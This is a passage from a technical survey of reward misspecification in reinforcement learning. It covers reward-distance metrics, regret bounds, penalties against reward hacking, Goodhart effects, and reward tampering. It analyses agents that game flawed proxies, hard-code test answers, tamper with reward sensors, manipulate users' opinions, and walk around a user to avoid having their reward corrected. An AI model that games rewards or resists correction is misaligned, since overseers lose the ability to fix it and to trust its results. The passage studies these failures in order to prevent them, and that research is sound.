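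J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

whenever the proxy rates π₂ at least as high as π₁. The left side is the true value lost by moving from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible true values, so the bound limits the share of that gap that an agent can lose. This covers agents that stop short of the optimum as well as perfect ones. For example, if the proxy is the reward with the −7, an agent that starts by shuttling between A and B, with a true value of 2, can raise its proxy value by never leaving A, which has a true value of 0.

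A distance bounds worst-case regret from below if there is also a positive constant L such that some pair of policies of this kind loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Without a lower bound, the distance could be large even when worst-case regret is small.

All STARC distances have both properties. For the upper bound, if the distance is small, the standardised rewards differ little, so each policy has nearly the same value under both. The loss is at most twice that difference in value. Undoing the standardisation multiplies this loss by the size of the canonical true reward. That size is large only if true values also vary widely, because the canonical form removes everything that doesn't affect the ranking.

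The argument for the lower bound treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Each reward function divides this space into flat slices of equal value, and if two rewards aren't equivalent, their slices are tilted relative to each other. The points for the available policies fill a region that contains a small ball, so we can pick two policies at opposite ends of the ball that lie on the same proxy slice. The proxy rates them equally, but their true values differ by an amount that grows with the angle between the slices. STARC distances are proportional to this angle up to constant factors.

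Any two distances with both properties therefore agree up to constant factors, and Skalse and colleagues call their result essentially a complete answer to how to measure reward distance. But the constants can be large. If one divides each reward function by the gap between its best and worst values and then takes the largest difference in any entry, their proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, U is 200, so the distance must be at most 0.0005 to guarantee that the agent loses no more than a tenth of the possible value.

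### The case against EPIC

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither property. In the two-state example, staying in A can never lead to B. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for that impossible step, but the first gives 3 for each step in B and the second gives −3. In this environment they rank all policies in opposite orders, yet their EPIC distance is only about 0.003 because the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, because it is multiplied by the size of the reward, which the 1,000 inflates. But the bound is then too loose to be useful in an environment where no policy can gain or lose more than 3.

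EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. Suppose a reward is zero except for one action in one state, where it gives 1 if the agent stays put and 0.5 if it moves to a particular neighbour. Swapping the 1 and the 0.5 produces a reward at a positive EPIC distance from the original, but the ranking of policies never changes, because both versions give that action a positive expected reward whenever one of the two outcomes is possible.

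DARD's canonical form isn't always a shaped version of the original reward, so the two might rank policies differently. Wulfe and colleagues also prove no regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states in a fixed cycle, where actions have no effect. Two rewards that differ only on impossible steps agree on the value of every policy there, but the DARD distance between them is above zero.

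In EPIC's defence, the impossible step might become possible after deployment, and then the 1,000 would matter and the two rewards would mostly agree. Gleave and colleagues also point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because regret is always zero where actions have no effect. EPIC is therefore a reasonable choice if the deployment environment is unknown. A designer who knows the environment, or can sample from it, gets a stronger guarantee from STARC, but must measure the distance again if the environment changes.

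### How well the distances track regret

Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models for a task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They then trained agents on each model and scored the agents on the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Agents trained on the true reward itself scored −5.2 in the original maze and −6.6 in the altered one.

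| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance | Original maze | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true reward's values | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons of trajectories | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separates the two good rewards from the two bad ones, but four models are too few to show how precisely it predicts regret.

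Wulfe and colleagues found a case where EPIC ranks two learned rewards in the wrong order. For a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from the true reward's values led to a score of 82, and one learned from comparisons led to a score of 33. EPIC put the second reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the first). DARD ranked them correctly (0.050 for the first and 0.064 for the second), but that small difference gave little indication that the second reward's score would be less than half the first's.

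The largest comparison is by Skalse and colleagues, who generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how closely each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that uses the same norm. Another norm raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The norm mattered far more for EPIC's canonical form, where one combination cut the correlation to 0.052. Random environments and rewards may not resemble those designers work with, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact figures.

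Exact calculation is feasible only in small environments. When Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances by sampling in a continuous robot-arm task, the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was about 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order is correct, and they consider the estimates good enough for ranking rewards. But the exact distance for the negative is 2, and unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart, so noise seems to move every estimate towards 1.41. A regret bound depends on the distance itself, so an estimate of 0.90 for two equivalent rewards can't be used to calculate a useful one.

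### When the data cover only some steps

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers how to compare reward functions when only a limited sample of steps is available. A grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. The usual way of estimating EPIC divides by the number of steps that should be in the sample. When most of those steps are missing, the averages are wrong, so shaping no longer cancels.

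The paper that introduces the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) tests how missing data affects EPIC, using eight states and 1,000 random shapings of the same reward. When the sample included every step, EPIC's canonical value for a given step was the same under every shaping. With about a third of the steps missing, it varied with a standard deviation of 2.84, which rose to 7.36 with 77% missing. SRRD adds four more averages to the canonical form, chosen so that shaping cancels for the states that follow one another in the data. Its canonical values varied less than EPIC's in the same test.

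Nyanhongo and colleagues chose not to build on STARC because its canonical form requires a value for every state. They argue that calculating these values iteratively can take as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues say their distances take little computation, since they require evaluating only a fixed policy, not searching for the best one. SRRD has an upper bound on regret, but the proof that it is robust to missing steps assumes that almost all steps that follow the environment's own transitions are present. In one of the main experiments, SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at identifying which agent a learned reward came from, but that is a different task from predicting regret.

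### Small average error, large regret

No distance can detect an error in a part of the environment that the data hardly cover. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal. An agent that moves at random rarely gets there, and an expert almost never does. The EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 with steps from the random agent and 0.00005 with steps from the expert, smaller than for any of the learned rewards in the table. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The distance rose to 0.397 only with a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot often enough to reveal the problem.

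The same thing can happen to any learned reward whose designer checks its average error on the training data. Suppose the delivery robot crosses the school yard on one day in 10,000 in the data. The learned reward is correct for the other choices but gives 11 for the school yard instead of −50. The average error is only 0.0061, even though the error for the school yard is 61. Since the main road is worth 10, the optimal policy under the learned reward crosses the school yard every day and loses 60 points of true value each time. However small an average error the designer requires, the same mistake can pass the test if the choice is rare enough in the data, and training then makes that choice common.

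Low average error is enough to keep regret low if it is small compared with the frequency of the rarest step. If every step makes up at least a share q of the data and the average error is e, no single error can exceed e/q. By the limit for entry-by-entry errors, the regret is then at most 2e / (q(1 − γ)). The robot makes only one choice, so its limit is 2e/q, or 122 here. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 would require an average error of 0.00005 or less. With a million equally common steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum average error would be about 0.000000005.

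The requirement set by the constant K in Gleave and colleagues' bound is less demanding, because the data need to cover only the steps that the two optimal policies take. But the designer doesn't know in advance which steps the learned reward will make optimal. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering plausible steps broadly, without wasting data on impossible ones.

Developers often regularise training by penalising the agent for departing from the policy that produced the data, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. With a standard penalty of strength β, the optimal policy chooses each option with probability proportional to its probability in the data times e^(learned reward/β). Suppose the robot took the main road on all the other days. At β = 0.2, it would cross the school yard on about 1.5% of days, and at β = 0.1 on about 69%. If the learned reward for the school yard were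 30 instead of 11, the average error would rise only from 0.0061 to 0.008, but β would have to be above about 2.2 to keep the robot out of the school yard on at least half of its days. The average error grows in proportion to the size of the mistake, while the odds of the bad choice grow exponentially, so a penalty strong enough for one learned reward can fail for another with almost the same average error.

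## Guarantees for imperfect rewards under limited optimisation

Since 2023, several researchers have worked out how far an agent can optimise a flawed proxy before the true value might fall. To use their results, a designer has to know something about how the proxy relates to the true reward.

### Proxies that work for current behaviour

Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as people drive in the usual way. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers generally choose proxies like this, by imagining typical behaviour and finding a reward that captures what they want in those cases. They therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with lower true value than the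 reference policy. This condition on proxies is much easier to meet than unhackability, because the proxy may be very wrong about anything the reference policy never does.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward. It uses a policy's score, which is its value multiplied by 1 − γ, and its visit shares, which are its visit counts multiplied by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. For a new policy that does nothing the reference policy never does,

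true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²].

Each gain is the new policy's score minus the reference policy's. The standard deviations σ_true and σ_proxy describe how much each reward varies over the reference policy's visits, so dividing by them puts the two gains on a common scale. The last term is an allowance for disagreement between the rewards. It grows as the correlation weakens and as the new policy moves away from the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence measures that movement:

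χ² = Σ (new share − reference share)² / reference share, summed over all states and actions.

The proof writes the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. Over the reference policy's visits, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ², so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

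Suppose the delivery robot takes the main road on half its days and the back road on almost all the others, but crosses the school yard on one day in 10,000. With the original rewards for each route, the correlation is about 0.96. The table shows the theorem applied to two new policies.

| New policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true change | Actual true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the main road | 1 | 2.0 | At least +1.5 | +2.0 |
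| Always the school yard | 9,999 | 1.8 | At least −60.5 | −58.0 |

The proxy gains are nearly the same, but the allowance is 0.29 standard deviations for the main road and 28.7 for the school yard. An agent that maximises the guarantee instead of the proxy therefore has no reason to cross the school yard. Such an agent maximises the proxy score minus λ√χ², where λ is σ_proxy × √(1 − r²), or about 0.57 here.

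The proxy gain can never exceed √χ² standard deviations. The guarantee is positive only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is 29% for a correlation of 0.96 and 87% for a correlation of 0.5. The factor 1/r might suggest that a weaker correlation gives a larger guarantee, but the largest possible guarantee for a given χ² rises with r. (Laidlaw and colleagues' text describes it as falling, which contradicts their own formula.)

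Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the reference under both rewards, but the bound is not positive for any policy. Maximising the bound then gives no reason to leave the reference policy, which avoids hacking but guarantees no improvement. The theorem also can't guarantee that a new solution is an improvement. If the robot could save time by using a bridge it has never crossed, χ² would be infinite.

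### Why measure visits instead of action probabilities

Developers usually penalise changes in action probabilities when they train language models. The standard measure of these changes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one.

Small changes in action probabilities can add up over many steps. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step while it works and loses 1 point per step once it has permanently broken. At each step while the machine works, the reference policy has a 1% chance of pressing a button that breaks it, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only about 0.004 at each of these steps and zero after the machine breaks. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time the machine spends broken rises from 50% to 66%.

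Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that penalising differences in action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement. Their proxy reverses the rewards for the working and broken machine but agrees with the true reward elsewhere, so the two rewards are positively correlated overall. If the discount factor is closer to 1 and the machine breaks correspondingly less often, the difference in action probabilities shrinks towards zero, but the worse policy still raises the share of time spent broken from about a half to two thirds. So for any penalty strength, there is an environment where the penalised objective favours the worse policy. The proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared.

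For a language model that writes one response to one prompt, the two approaches are equivalent, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

They also prefer chi-squared (χ²) divergence to KL divergence because it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. If the delivery robot always took the main road, the KL divergence would be 0.69 and χ² would be 1. If it always crossed the school yard, the KL divergence would be 9.2 and χ² would be 9,999.

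### Results in four settings

The method needs the ratio between the two policies' visit shares, which is hard to calculate in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' visits. They tested the method on Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and on a language model. In the insulin task, they reversed the earlier roles, so the patient's health was the true reward and cost was the proxy.

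The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, action probabilities | Chi-squared, visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
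| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was much worse than keeping the reference policy in all four settings. The chi-squared penalty on visits prevented this. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic task.

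Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the "true" reward for the language model, but found that it could also be hacked. So they also had another language model compare the trained models' responses with the reference model's. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in each of the five runs. With the KL penalty, the median was nearly as high, but one run won only 12%.

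Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have. The choice matters a lot. In the traffic task, setting the chi-squared penalty on visits to a quarter of its best strength gave a median of −54 thousand, almost as bad as using no penalty.

### Why true value can rise and then fall

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, training on a proxy often raises the true value at first and lowers it later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically.

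If each policy is a point given by its visit counts, the available policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. The angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards, after removing the parts that can't affect how policies are ranked, is one of the STARC distances. If this angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the true value until the path reaches a face. The path then has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true value.

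For example, suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 3 and 2. The polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner.

| Stage | Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Path reaches an edge | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |

At first, training mostly takes probability from action one, the worst action under both rewards. Once that probability is zero, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing action two with action three, which lowers the true value.

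Each turn leaves the path less closely aligned with the proxy, so the risk increases as training continues. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this kind of path.

They measured how often the fall occurs in grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and another random reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true value rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Such falls are therefore common in small random tasks, but real designers don't produce their errors by mixing in random rewards.

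### When to stop

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, where θ is less than 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues use this limit to decide when training should stop. For each step from one policy to the next, calculate

proxy gain / (distance between the visit counts × size of the proxy).

This is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy's direction. If it is below sin θ, the step makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with at least one possible true reward, and would lower the value under that reward. The designer should stop before the first such step. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and its corollary are correct.)

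In the three-action example, the cosine is 1 for the first part of the path and about 0.33 for the second, so the rule stops training at the edge if θ is above about 19 degrees. The actual angle is 38 degrees. A designer who knew this would stop at a true value of 2.4, but one who wrongly believed it was at most 15 degrees would continue to the end and finish with 2.

The rule prevented a fall in true reward in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller for small angles. The rule stops as soon as a step could be harmful under one possible true reward, even if the step would help under nearly all the others. If the proxy in the example were exactly right but the designer knew only that the angle was at most 38 degrees, stopping would give 2.6 instead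 of 3.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound have the same geometry. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle θ in a space that weights each state and action by how often the reference policy visits it, so √(1 − r²) is sin θ. The bound is positive under the same condition that makes a step safe under the stopping rule.

However, the guarantee depends on how the choices are weighted. The delivery robot's proxy has a correlation of 0.96 with the true reward because the reference policy rarely crosses the school yard. If all four choices are weighted equally, the angle between the rewards is about 110 degrees, and no step is guaranteed to be safe.

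### Optimising against the worst possible true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep Laidlaw and colleagues' assumption but calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain in standard deviations is at least

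r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The expression under the last square root leaves out the part of the policy change in the proxy's direction, since the correlation already determines how that part affects the true reward. In the delivery example, the guarantee for always taking the main road rises from 1.5 to 1.98 points, close to the actual gain of 2.01. For the school yard, the bound is −58.0, which matches the actual loss. Both bounds are positive for the same policies, so the newer one guarantees larger gains but doesn't certify any additional policies.

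On the earlier tasks, Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' agents and were competitive on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' agents sometimes did things the reference policy never did, because their discriminator had too little training. Training it for longer reduced this behaviour. In the worst case, the reward for such behaviour could be arbitrarily low, so Liu and colleagues exclude it from the worst-case scores and report it separately.

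A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows the designer which features the agent might exploit. It helps less when the designer has left out a feature. In tests where the true reward included features missing from the proxy, such as commuting time, it lost much of its advantage.

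### When errors have heavy tails

The usual KL limit can fail even for a language model that writes a single response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and examines how often the reference policy produces outputs with very large errors. The errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.

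For example, suppose the error exceeds any t above 1 with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises the probability of an error above t to 10/t and leaves the relative frequencies of all other outputs unchanged. The table compares this case with a light-tailed error that exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

| Errors made more common | New probability | Heavy tail: proxy gain | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: proxy gain | Light tail: KL |
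|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the agent can get the same proxy gain with almost no KL divergence by producing errors that are rarer but more extreme. If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, the average true reward doesn't change.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy values under any KL limit above zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, the largest possible gain in true reward shrinks to zero as the limit tightens. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. A limit on chi-squared divergence would exclude the policies in the table, for which χ² is about 100,000 and 100 million. More generally, such a limit caps the proxy gain if the proxy has finite variance.

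The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think the proxy value and the divergence will more likely both grow, possibly along with the true value. With a fixed KL limit, they expect the gain in true value to be near zero.

For light-tailed errors, they prove a much better result. If the error is also independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Independence is essential. Suppose only mediocre responses, with true rewards between −1 and 1, have errors. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to mediocre responses with large errors. As one selects for ever higher scores, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give 0, but among the mediocre responses the better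 ones need smaller errors to reach a high score.)

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available reward models. For one of them, the scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.026 in reward. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for that model, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

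However, light tails alone don't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in such models depend on the true reward, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad.

A designer can remove heavy tails by putting upper and lower limits on the reward. This is harmless if extreme values are only errors, but a stock-trading agent with a limited reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Limits also don't prevent ordinary hacking, such as hard-coding the expected answers to a coding test.

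### Estimating what the guarantees require

A designer can estimate the correlation by asking experts to judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and comparing their judgements with the proxy. For a learned reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε < 1 of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. In the delivery example, ε is about 0.08, so the correlation is at least about 0.92.

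A learned reward can have a low error and still correlate poorly with the true reward if the true reward hardly varies in the data. The learned reward that overrated the rarely crossed school yard had a tiny average error, but its correlation with the true reward would be −1 if the robot took the main road on all other days.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. A sample of 1,000 days has about a 90% chance of containing no school-yard crossing, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1 and λ would be zero, which removes the penalty. Deliberately underestimating the correlation is safer because it strengthens the penalty.

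Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. But the two rewards determine the actual correlation, so the guarantee holds only if the chosen r is no higher than that correlation.

The designer also has to estimate χ². In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the part of the discriminator's error that depends on sample size falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They found that estimates can still be unreliable for behaviour the reference policy rarely or never produces, which is where the penalty matters most.

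An upper limit on the angle is harder to justify. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements, or from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data. But the angle gives full weight to states and actions that current policies never visit, so experts would have to judge behaviour that nobody has seen. If their estimate is too low, the agent may do as badly as one trained without early stopping.

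The shape of the error distribution's tail may be the hardest to check, because it depends on the rarest outputs. In the heavy-tailed example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A sample of 16,000 would almost certainly contain none, yet a policy that made them common could gain 15 points of proxy reward.

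## Removing the incentive to alter the reward process

The guarantees for limited optimisation assume that the proxy is a fixed function of what the agent does. In practice, the reward comes from a program, a sensor or a person's feedback, and the agent may be able to change any of these. The delivery robot's proxy counts parcels, so a robot that can edit the counter can get a high reward without delivering anything. If the state records the edit, the definition of hackability covers this case, but it gives no method for removing the incentive.

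### When the observed reward may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as a corrupt-reward MDP. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so it observes a reward of 1 there, whatever the true reward is.

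If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent is guaranteed to do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another that produces the same observations but has the opposite true rewards. Suppose the robot spends each of 100 steps either in the shower, where it observes 1, or baking cakes, where it observes 0. Both observations are correct in the first world and corrupt in the second, where the shower is worth 0 and baking is worth 1. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, however much experience it gets, because its observations are the same in both. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true totals in the two worlds add up to 100. The best policy for each world earns 100, so the robot falls at least 50 short in one of them.

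Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in the laboratory, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They show that an agent can still lose 1 − 1/n per step in environments with n risky states, only two of them corrupt. With ten risky states, the loss is 0.9. This applies both to an agent that maximises observed reward and to one that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Each settles in the state that looks best, but that state has the lowest true reward in another environment with identical observations.

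Without decoupled feedback, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reward in the shower against observations from elsewhere. Decoupled feedback makes this possible, for example by letting the agent ask someone in the kitchen about the shower. The agent can learn the true reward in finite expected time if it can reach every state and can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most one state is corrupt, observing from three states is enough, because at least two of them give the correct reward.

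This vote works only if the error depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. A person who misjudges showers will misjudge them from every room, and Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors probably need different assumptions.

An agent without decoupled feedback can limit its losses by quantilising, or choosing at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt and the threshold is about 0.97, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. This bound requires at least 32 of the 1,000 states to be above the threshold. In its simplest form, it also requires that the agent can stay in whichever state it chooses.

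### A diagram test for incentives

A corrupt-reward MDP describes the corruption but not whether the agent gains by causing it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to examine such questions. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, the utility it maximises and other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe.

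One example is a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision is which posts to show, the utility is the number of clicks, and the user's opinions are a third variable. Arrows run from posts to clicks, from posts to opinions, and from opinions to clicks. The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, without manipulating the user into clicking more predictably.

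The test is whether a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable in question, to the utility. Here, a path leads from posts through opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to influence opinions. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, this incentive exists if the agent's expected utility would change when its decision stays the same but the variable takes the value that a different decision would have produced.

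For example, suppose neutral posts get 30 clicks per 100 views. Polarising posts get 50 because they change the user's opinions, and would get only 20 if those opinions stayed the same. Polarising posts are optimal, and they would lose 30 clicks if the user still had the opinions that neutral posts produce, so there is an incentive to change the user's opinions. The designers could instead reward the clicks that a fixed model predicts from the user's original opinions. No arrow then leads from the changed opinions to the utility, and neutral posts become optimal, with 30 predicted clicks compared with 20 for polarising posts.

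*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves both directions of the test. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect the utility, so no model that fits the diagram contains the incentive. If there is a path, at least one model that fits the diagram contains the incentive, but others may not. For example, clicks might not depend on opinions. The test can therefore rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. Ruling one out also depends on the diagram being right, because each missing arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another.

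Without an incentive, the redesigned system might still change opinions as a side effect. The test also doesn't identify an agent's motives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from a control incentive. Intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable.

### Judging the future by today's reward

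*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the test to two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, or change the information the function receives.

They illustrate the first kind with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants a reward of 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the program starts with the signs reversed. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both signs. Two other squares let the agent flip the signs itself. The table shows how optimal agents of four designs behave and what the final true reward would be if the grid contained one rock and one diamond.

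| Design | Behaviour | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Makes both objects pay and collects both | 0 |
| Uses today's reward and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects the rock | −1 |
| Uses today's reward and ignores changes to it | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 |
| Learns the intended reward from the user | Goes to the user, then collects the diamond | 1 |

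The first agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. In its diagram, a path leads from its action through tomorrow's reward function to tomorrow's reward, so the agent can increase its reward by changing that function.

The next two designs use a remedy that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function, not the one it will have by then, so changing the function no longer raises the score directly. However, an agent that plans for changes can predict that a new function would later make it act in ways its current function scores low. It therefore has an incentive to keep its current function, even if that function is wrong, so it walks around the user.

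The third agent plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, although it will in fact follow whatever function it has at the time. It therefore has no incentive to resist correction or to seek it. In this grid, the user stands on the agent's direct route, but in another layout the agent might never meet the user and would go on collecting rocks. The agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

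The result for the third agent requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on the function itself. The first assumption fails if other agents can inspect the function. The agent might then gain by changing its function to convince them that it will cooperate.

In the second kind of tampering, the agent sees four squares through a camera and can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. If it sticks on four, it receives the reward for four diamonds even though the goal area is empty. A history-based reward function that gives reward only for following one known good policy would remove the incentive to tamper, but it is as impractical as the earlier single-policy constructions.

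Another option, which Everitt and colleagues take from Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's own estimate of the world's state. An agent that predicts its observations well has to keep track of the pictures, so its estimate of the number of diamonds need not rise when it adds a picture. However, the reward function must interpret this estimate correctly, and the observations must contain enough information to show whether the agent has done the task. The agent may also have an incentive to preserve its current method of forming estimates, unless it ignores future changes to that method too.

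These remedies remove incentives to tamper, but they don't show how to specify a good reward. Everitt and colleagues present them as design principles and say the next step is to turn them into practical algorithms and test them.

### Agents that learn their reward while acting

The fourth agent in the table treats what the user tells it as evidence about the intended reward. It has no incentive to falsify this evidence, but it does have an incentive to gather more, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this could lead it to forcefully interrogate the user. The designer also has to give the agent a model of how the user's instructions relate to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relationship from data. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

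Learning can also go wrong if the agent's actions help determine which reward it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward, so the banker reward is easier to maximise.

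Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who maximises the reward it ends up with asks the mother, because she gives it the easier goal. It does so even if asking her lowers both rewards by 1 point, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child then accepts a certain loss, since asking the father would have been 1 point better judged by either reward.

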